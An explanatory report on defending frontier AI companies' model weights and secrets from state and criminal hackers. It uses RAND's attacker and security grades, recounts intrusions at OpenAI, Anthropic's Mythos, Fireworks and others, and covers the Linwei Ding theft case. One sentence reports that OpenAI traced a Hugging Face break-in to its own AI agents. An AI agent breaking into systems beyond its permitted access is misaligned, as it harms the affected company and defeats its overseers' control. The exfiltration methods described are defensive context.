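# Protecting AI companies' secrets from state-sponsored hackers

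## What AI companies keep secret, who wants it, and how protection is graded

Companies that develop the most advanced AI systems hold secrets that foreign intelligence services want, chiefly the trained models and the methods for building better ones. Protecting these secrets is an unusual computer security problem because the possible thieves include the best-funded hackers in the world and a single set of files holds much of the value.

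The main worry is that spies working for a state will break into a leading company's network and copy its best model without the company noticing. The state could then run the copy in its own data centres for any purpose it likes. If the known developers later agreed to slow down or to hold back some dangerous ability, their agreement would not bind a state that nobody knew had the model.

How realistic this is depends on the skill of the attackers and the quality of the defences. People in the field usually grade each on its own scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation.

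### What a thief would get

Model weights are the numbers set inside a model during training, and anyone with the file that holds them and enough computers can run the model. For a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its day, the file takes up terabytes. RAND (2024) focused its study on weights because they combine the computing time, data and accumulated techniques that make a model expensive. By the estimates it cites, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model, a few people who understand machine learning, and the architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which he may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a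 word), or less than $5,000 per billion. Running the model day and night for a whole ministry takes far more hardware, so the file is worth more to a state with large data centres than to a gang.

Stealing a model lets the thief escape the company's safeguards, as Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, explained in an interview titled *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A company can watch what its customers ask a model to do, but it cannot watch a copy on somebody else's machines, and a thief can remove the refusals trained into the model by training it a little further. Nevo said that whether a stolen model loses its value when newer ones come out depends on what the thief wants it for. In a race between countries it loses value with time, though it might still save the thief years. It remains just as useful to someone who wants to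 do harm with it, even if a better model exists elsewhere.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, and they are held in code, documents and people's heads. RAND's companion report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen insight can improve every later model the thief builds, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these can still sell the insight. Because an insight may also be short enough to explain in a few spoken sentences, the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person or system can access only the part they need.

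A less discussed asset is the unreleased output of a company's internal models, including code, answers and research results. A thief can use this output directly. If he has his own model, computers and training staff, he can also train on it, a practice called distillation, which copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. Plans are the easiest secrets to use, because a thief only has to read the launch dates, chip orders or negotiating positions in them. They also include plans for the company's defences, and RAND recommends that companies facing state attackers treat the details of how they guard their weights as sensitive.

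RAND also had a practical reason for starting with weights. The files are large and few people need to read them in full, so they are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

### Copying, and why it differs from other losses

A company whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy, and its systems keep working, so it has to notice the copying or the exfiltration, which means moving the stolen data out of its systems. Discovering the theft does not undo the loss. The company cannot change what a stolen model is able to do, as it could change a stolen password, and it cannot recall any further copies the thief has made. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Those leaks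 became public, but an intelligence service has every reason to keep its copy secret.

The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, gives some idea of how long intruders can stay hidden. Hackers planted a backdoor in the updates of a widely used software product, and 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers then targeted more than 200 of these more closely, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity firm FireEye. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to sponsor the group, and that it went undetected for about 14 months. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, but if it is even roughly right, a company having no publicly known breaches is weak evidence that it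 has kept its secrets.

Stealing a secret also differs from sabotaging a model. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (who can read something) from integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether it works when needed). RAND dealt only with confidentiality, so it left out attacks such as data poisoning, where someone plants bad examples in the material a company trains on. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others, lists both theft and sabotage as things a national policy should deter. One break-in may well permit both. RAND cites a 2010 *Wired* story headed "'Google' Hackers Had Ability to Alter Source Code". Defenders who hold a clean reference copy can find an alteration by comparing it with the running system, but that comparison won't show whether somebody has read a file.

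### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades operations by what it calls operational capacity, or OC, on a scale from an amateur's weekend project to a state's top priority.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Who typically runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, or better hackers firing at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
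| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

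Grades apply to individual operations, so the same agency may run OC4 operations all year and OC5 operations only rarely. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It therefore matters to an AI company how badly a state wants its model compared with the state's other targets.

States can also do more than their budgets suggest. Attackers at OC4 and above have legal cover at home and can intercept communications on the networks that carry them. Agencies have usually already paid for their tools and can reuse them. The most prized tools exploit zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report such flaws to the government, which passes them to its offensive hackers. RAND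 cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Both figures are uncertain. A firmer but older figure for the US comes from documents that the *Washington Post* reported on, which show that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

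RAND puts insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by people with legitimate access, in OC3 alongside crime syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but defending against either takes a similar level of investment. States can also recruit insiders, so the number of people with access matters. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo asked listeners to imagine 50 employees who can read the weights, each of whom the company trusts with 98 percent confidence. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so a leak is nearly twice as likely as no leak. The 98 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that each employee's honesty is independent of the others', but the example shows how quickly small doubts about individual employees add up.

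### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND assessed these attackers against a list of 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. The table gives one example from each category, with its feasibility score for four of the five grades.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
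| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering, such as tricking staff into giving up a password | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | A deliberate backdoor in a security product | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | An extra, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Model extraction, working out weights from a model's responses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
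| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Digital access across an air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

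A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20, so that 5 means more than 80 percent. The experts assumed an average technology company with only the most common defences, plus any particular defence the attack was aimed at. "Success" means that one step brings the attacker closer to the weights. A real theft takes several steps, so its overall chance of success may be much lower than the chance for any single step. But attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is nearly 90 percent.

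By RAND's scores, a crime syndicate has almost no chance of placing an agent among the job applicants, while a top-priority state operation is almost certain to succeed. Social engineering, by contrast, gets a 3 even for amateurs. Of the 38 vectors, crime syndicates and insiders get the top score on two, standard state operations on nine, and top-priority state operations on 20. RAND is inconsistent about how many vectors are open only to states. It gives the number as eight in its text and "about a dozen" in a summary figure, while its scores yield nine.

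The scores come from interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and people inside AI companies, followed by rounds of comment and workshops. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND describes the scores as a rough, rounded average of opinion rather than a calculated mean, because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least reliable for attacks by states. They also date from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all the AI-specific attacks as liable to change very rapidly.

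### Five levels of defence

RAND defined a matching security level for each grade of attacker, from SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system should probably stop an OC3 attacker, and so on up the scale, though the wording is weaker for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at which level. A defence against a given attack goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for that attack. Side-channel attacks, for example, recover secrets from the physical traces of computing, such as power use or sound. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives the example of a phone on a desk whose microphone reveals a password typed on the computer beside it. These attacks score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 from OC1 to OC5, so protection against them starts at SL4, with shielding from eavesdropping and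 the simplest signal-reading tricks. SL5 adds artificial noise and deliberate time delays. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so a programme against insider threats appears at SL3. RAND then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, because defences interact and some must back up others.

SL1 is competent ordinary practice, such as multi-factor login, logs of who opened sensitive files, and a reputable cloud provider's data centre. At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks copies across its network, and brings in outsiders to look for weaknesses. SL2 does not defend against insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at this level. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying them hard, and sensitive actions may need more than one person's approval. Two independent layers of security also protect the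 weights, so that a single failure does not expose them.

An SL4 company must assume that the attacker has a stock of zero-days, and at critical points it doesn't rely on software alone. It uses hardware to enforce an outbound data limit, which restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It also adopts confidential computing, in which hardware keeps a running program's data encrypted and inaccessible even to the machine's operator. Such hardware can also provide attestation, a signed proof of which software it is running. The company bans personal devices near the machines, vets its investors, and needs four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3. At SL5, it needs eight layers, keeps the weights behind an air gap except for the copies that serve users, and lets nobody near them without supervision.

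In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Some of the experts rejected the top of the scale, either because they thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker or because they thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. No public evidence settles these disputes, because it would have to come from failed OC5 operations, which neither attackers nor defenders publicize.

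Even so, the scheme remains in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales and base their own levels for insights on them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for SL5 data centers that only run finished models. The design's drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software. Other specialists have drafted a standard for SL5.

### Where the leading companies stand

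Published estimates put the leading companies at about SL3 or a little below. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, describes frontier companies' defences as broadly equivalent to SL3, enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not nation-states, and cites reported lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most of them at SL2 to SL3 and says SL5 could take five years of research and development. These estimates are commentators' informed opinions. The reported lapses show that a defence failed on some occasion, which isn't enough to establish a company's level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 specialists, say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

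A single security level is a crude measure of a whole company because the routes to its weights are largely independent. RAND stresses that spending more to defend one route does not make up for a gap in another. A company might meet nearly every SL3 requirement and still have left an old copy of its weights on a poorly guarded server, in which case its protection against a thief who finds that copy is only as good as the server's.

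Outsiders have no good way to check AI companies' defences. The more than 20 leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing the security of AI companies seventh among the most important things still to develop. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. But there is independent reason to think checking is difficult. A company that published its defences in enough detail for strangers to verify them would also be helping attackers, and RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share everything. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own statements, leaks, and the incidents that somebody happened to detect.

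If SL3 is about right, these defences fall short against OC4 operations, which a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year. Those are well below the billion-dollar operation at the top of the scale.

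## Known intrusions at AI companies, from OpenAI in 2023 to the supplier compromises of 2026

Most of the publicly known break-ins at AI companies appear to be the work of criminals, hobbyists or unidentified people. Investigators have linked only one of the main cases to a state, and the group they blamed was after money. Even so, intruders have read internal discussions at OpenAI, accessed some of its source code and used an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a spy has taken a frontier model's weights, but it is hard to know how reassuring that is.

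### The OpenAI forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. Two people described the breach anonymously to *The New York Times*, whose article also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). They said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The article leaves out how the hacker got in and how OpenAI noticed.

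OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, because they took the hacker for a private individual, knew of no link to a foreign state, and so saw no threat to national security. The public found out in July 2024.

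Both reasons are open to doubt. A forum where researchers discuss new technology probably contains algorithmic insights, which a foreign service may well want more than a customer list. A company that knows of no link to a foreign state may not have looked hard enough, and the FBI is better equipped to investigate. A hacker working alone can also sell what he takes. The executives may still have been right in this case, since the article contains no evidence of a buyer or a sponsor.

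After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical work at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information to outsiders, but that the real motive was political. He also said on a podcast that OpenAI's security could not protect its key secrets if foreign agents infiltrated the company. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company appreciated his concerns, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

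The public record doesn't settle why he lost his job, but an employee fired for leaking can still be right about security. The breach gives his memo some support, because a hacker with no state behind him, as far as OpenAI knew, had been reading its researchers' technical discussions. It doesn't show how well the systems holding the models would have stood up to a foreign service, since the hacker never entered them. By July 2024 OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the *Times* that the company needed the best minds and that this came with some risks. Federal and California law would in any case stop OpenAI from turning people away because of their nationality.

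### In through suppliers and shared code

The better-documented cases since late 2025 began at the leading AI developers' suppliers or in free software that the developers and many others use. This fits RAND's assessment that such attacks are likely to succeed even when a crime syndicate attempts them.

The least serious case involved Mixpanel, a firm that measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. In November 2025 an intruder exported a dataset from Mixpanel's systems. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers, but it did not contain passwords, keys or chats. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. The data would not help anyone build a model, but OpenAI warned users that attackers could use it to write convincing phishing messages.

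An attacker who compromises an open-source package can get into many companies at once. A package is ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing their own, and automated systems often fetch new versions without anyone checking them. The main version of Axios, a package for handling web requests, is downloaded over 100 million times a week. On 31 March 2026, in an episode that lasted about three hours, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published two malicious releases of Axios. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened on a computer that installed one. A script ran automatically and fetched a backdoor suited to Windows, macOS or Linux. To hide its traces, the script then tried to delete itself and replace an altered file with a clean one. The backdoor contacted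 the attacker's server every 60 seconds and could list files and run commands.

That was long enough for an automated process at OpenAI to download and run one of the releases. The process signs the company's Mac apps, which means attaching a certificate that proves they come from OpenAI. A thief with the certificate could have passed off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably did not get it, given the timing and order of the steps, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI blamed its own configuration, which used whatever version a movable label pointed to instead of one fixed version and had no waiting period for new releases.

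OpenAI sped up the introduction of such controls but had not finished when, in May 2026, malware spread through TanStack, a different open-source library. It infected two employees' computers because they did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. The intruders took a limited number of credentials and, according to the company, no code. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products. OpenAI found no sign that anybody had misused the credentials or reached its intellectual property. It had hired an outside forensics firm, which makes the finding more credible, although the public has only OpenAI's summary. Of the attacks on OpenAI in this period, this one came closest to its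 technical secrets.

The poisoning of another package, LiteLLM, may have done AI companies more harm. LiteLLM connects programs to AI services. One of its users was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies hit, in a statement quoted in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects had leaked were unconfirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Meta still paused its work with Mercor, according to a *WIRED* story cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun investigations.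 They had reason to worry, because anyone who knows what a developer pays experts to write can guess which abilities it is trying to improve.

### Outsiders inside Mythos

Data from Mercor reportedly also helped a group of outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws and that Anthropic had given to only about 40 companies. According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a handful of people in a private chat group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that earlier hackers had obtained through Mercor. It had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story on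 21 April 2026. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

The group could query Mythos, but this was much less serious than having its weights because Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. Even so, access alone had become worth protecting. In mid-2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the *Times* that the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. Less than two years later, Anthropic was holding back Mythos because of the harm it might do, and people from a chat group were using it within a day.

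### The hosting companies

Many AI products run on the machines of specialised hosting companies, which also became targets in 2026. In July Hugging Face, which hosts open models, announced a break-in (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI later traced it to its own AI agents. Criminal attacks followed in the autumn. Read and McCarthy, of the security firm Wiz, counted nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October alone (*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, 2026). Wiz's count had reached 14 by early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In several cases the attackers wanted keys to AI models, which they could use at the victim's expense or resell. Wiz found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame a single group.

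Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two of these breaches. In the first, somebody used Fireworks' internal credentials to get into customers' accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the second, attackers hit a cloud provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

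One of the keys that Fireworks exposed belonged to Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* follows what an attacker did with it:

1. The key opened a storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks, and the attacker copied records of coding sessions from it.
2. Some of the records contained credentials, which let the attacker into Cursor's business software and some archived code.
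3. With another stolen credential, the attacker placed a doctored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace on 29 October.

The doctored copy stayed there for about 11 hours and tried to install a backdoor for remote login. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that up to 5,000 developers were exposed. They thought they were installing Anthropic's software, but the attackers did not need to break into Anthropic to reach them.

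### How the victims found out, and whom they blamed

| Incident | How it came to light | Who was blamed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Mixpanel noticed the intruder, and sent OpenAI the copied dataset 16 days later | Nobody named | OpenAI |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, spring 2026 | Mercor confirmed its breach after the wider attack on LiteLLM | TeamPCP, a group linked to extortion, for poisoning LiteLLM | The Record; Larsen and colleagues |
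| Axios, March 2026 | Google's analysts observed the poisoned release the same day | UNC1069, a North Korea-linked group seeking money | Larsen and colleagues |
| Mythos, April 2026 | The users demonstrated their access to Bloomberg | The chat group, with no state involved as far as is known | The Next Web |
| TanStack, May 2026 | OpenAI identified malicious activity on two devices | Nobody named | OpenAI |
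| Fireworks, October 2026 | Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October | Financially motivated criminals for the first, nobody named for the second | Greig; Claims Journal |

Google attributed the Axios attack to UNC1069 because the backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before, and because the attacker's server had connections to the group's earlier infrastructure. This is fairly good evidence of who did it. But OpenAI was one of a huge number of Axios users, and nothing in this evidence indicates that the group was looking for AI secrets.

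An intelligence service could use the same routes, and might not have to steal the credentials itself. Larsen and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating after that spring's attacks. A service could buy credentials from the criminals who took them, then search for any that belong to an AI company.

### No confirmed theft of weights

As far as the companies have disclosed, none of these intruders copied a frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that an expert panel prepares for governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND's count of leaked models is consistent with this finding, because Meta and Mistral had already given the files to selected outsiders and the leaks didn't require a break-in.

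Fireworks has since provided the nearest thing to a case. In an earlier bulletin, the company reported no evidence that the first intruder had reached models, training data or queries, according to Infobae. On 9 November it revised this, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Inc. Russia also lists model weights among the data exposed in the second breach, whereas Greig mentions only datasets and other AI-related data. Any weights the attackers copied may well have been customers' own versions of open models, since Fireworks' business is giving developers access to such models. The customers named in the press, including Notion, Cursor and Uber, are not leading AI developers. The case is more useful as a warning about early statements, since "no evidence" of access in October meant only that the investigation had not found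 any yet.

### How much the silence is worth

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, reported that an official at an AI lab thought nobody had stolen the lab's work, since no similar Chinese model had appeared. That reasoning holds only if a thief would release what he stole and outsiders would recognise it.

An intelligence service has reasons to keep a stolen model secret. A company that learns of a theft will look for the way in and close it, and the service would lose its chance to steal the next model. The company's government might respond with sanctions or prosecutions. A public release would also let the company compare the copy with the original. The service loses little by keeping the theft secret, because it would want to hide many of its uses for the model anyway, such as finding flaws in foreign software.

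Stolen work is also hard to recognise. If an intelligence service passed stolen algorithmic insights to developers at home, their next models would improve, but improvement was expected anyway. The *Times* was already describing Chinese systems as nearly as powerful as the leading American ones in 2024, so a moderate gain from theft would not have stood out. The official's test could also give a false alarm, since a Chinese model that closely resembled the lab's might come from distillation or independent research.

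David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get into Mythos, China already had, but he offered no evidence that it had. The group's success does make it more likely that a capable intelligence service could have got in. Even if China did get in, it would not necessarily have the weights.

The lack of a public report is some evidence that no theft occurred, but its strength depends on how often a theft would have come to light by now. To use invented numbers, if someone initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that a spy has copied a certain company's weights, and that one in four such thefts would have become public, then 100 imaginary cases would include 70 with no theft and 22.5 with an unreported theft. The chance of a theft, given no public report, is therefore 22.5 out of 92.5, or about 24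 percent. If three in four thefts would have become public, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Someone who thinks spies usually stay hidden should therefore barely change their estimate because no theft has been reported.

Several things suggest that a good share of thefts would become known. Copying a file of several terabytes can leave traces in a company's network records. Running the stolen model takes engineers and data centre staff, any of whom might talk, and other countries' spies may be watching them. Thieves sometimes get caught, as Linwei Ding did after copying AI trade secrets from Google. OpenAI has also become more willing to disclose incidents, including one as minor as the breach at Mixpanel.

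However, OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for 15 months, and it became known only because two people talked to reporters. A government that learned of a theft through its own spies might keep quiet to protect them. State hackers can stay unnoticed for more than a year. The known cases also overrepresent intruders who did something conspicuous. Infobae reports that Wiz traced one stolen key, which thieves tested with a single query within 30 minutes. They then made only 14 to 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when they began a burst of about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The thieves needed the burst to profit from the key, but a spy looking for a way to the weights could stop after the low-volume calls.

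Criminals generally have to sell what they steal, use it or threaten to publish it, and any of these can expose them. The lack of any confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that no gang has held a frontier model for long. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence services, especially about what they may have taken in the past year, because even a theft that will eventually become public has had little time to do so.

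## The theft of AI trade secrets from Google by an employee

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed what is probably the best-documented theft of AI secrets. He used his own login, rather than hacking, to copy the company's confidential documents to a private account for almost a year. During that time a Chinese start-up offered him a senior job, and he later founded another start-up. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

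Ding took designs for chips and data centres, but not model weights. This kind of know-how is harder to protect than weights, and RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights describes what protecting it would require.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processors (GPUs) run efficiently in its data centres. Most AI companies train their models on GPUs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job entitled him to see confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software. The indictment gives only the prosecution's side, but the jury convicted him of stealing all seven categories of trade secret it lists.

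Three of the seven trade secrets concern the TPU, an AI chip that Google designed. They cover the chip's inner workings, the machines Google builds around it and the software that manages those machines. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two cover the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between servers. Together the documents described much of how Google joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer that can train a leading model. Anyone who wanted to use them would still have needed the chips, a data centre and many engineers.

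Ding uploaded Google's files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from the files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those. The Justice Department said this helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because a new PDF does not carry the original file's name or labels. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 files. At trial, prosecutors spoke of more than 500 confidential files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and the jury had to consider just over 100 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

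Three weeks after the first upload, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology was emailing Ding about a job as chief technology officer that paid 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company, although his contract forbade outside work in Google's line of business. In November 2023 he sent colleagues at Zhisuan a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

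### Why Google noticed so late

By the US Department of Justice's account, Google had a good many controls in place.

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Software logged certain transfers of data out of the network | It recorded the uploads, but Google did not find them until December 2023 |
| Only staff whose jobs concerned the secrets could open them | Ding's job qualified him |
| An alarm compared the place of a login with the place of a badge scan | A colleague scanned Ding's badge in California on three days when he was in China |
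| Staff travelling in China had limited network access | Ding could still upload files from there in December 2023, though Google noticed |
| Contracts and training told staff to keep secrets and avoid competing work | Ding signed the contract and broke it |

The badge trick was risky for Ding. If he had logged in from China on the days the trick was used, the mismatch should have set off the alarm it was presumably meant to avoid.

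Google caught Ding after he uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account, from China on 2 December 2023. Within six days, a Google investigator questioned him. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

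Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

The evidence had therefore been in Google's logs for up to 19 months. A search on 8 December, when the company already knew he was sending files to himself, would have found it three weeks sooner. The delay may have mattered, because Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to prosecutors cited in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. That means he did it after signing the statement.

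### What the court decided about China

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. For theft, they had to prove that he meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew the theft would harm the company. For espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one.

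Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. One of them told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime", as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports. In closing, the defence said prosecutors had no evidence that Ding meant to use the documents to benefit his start-up or the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government. By convicting him of theft, the jury accepted that the documents were trade secrets. To qualify, Google must, among other things, have taken reasonable measures to protect them, but documents protected well enough to meet that test can still be easy to steal.

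In June 2025, District Judge Vince Chhabria let the espionage charges against Ding go to trial, but wrote that the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, but on 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted him of the seven espionage counts. Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone who did, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

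The charges covered uploads up to April 2023, but the prosecution's best evidence about the Chinese state came from the end of that year. Ding quoted government policy in a presentation for investors and wrote an application to a state-sponsored talent programme, promising that his product would help China reach international standards in computing power. A memo from Zhisuan also named government agencies as possible customers. These documents may show what Ding wanted by the winter of 2023, but they are weak evidence of what he wanted when he copied the files.

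On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the sentence was well below the maximum of 10 years per count but above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also repay more than $189,000 and pay a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

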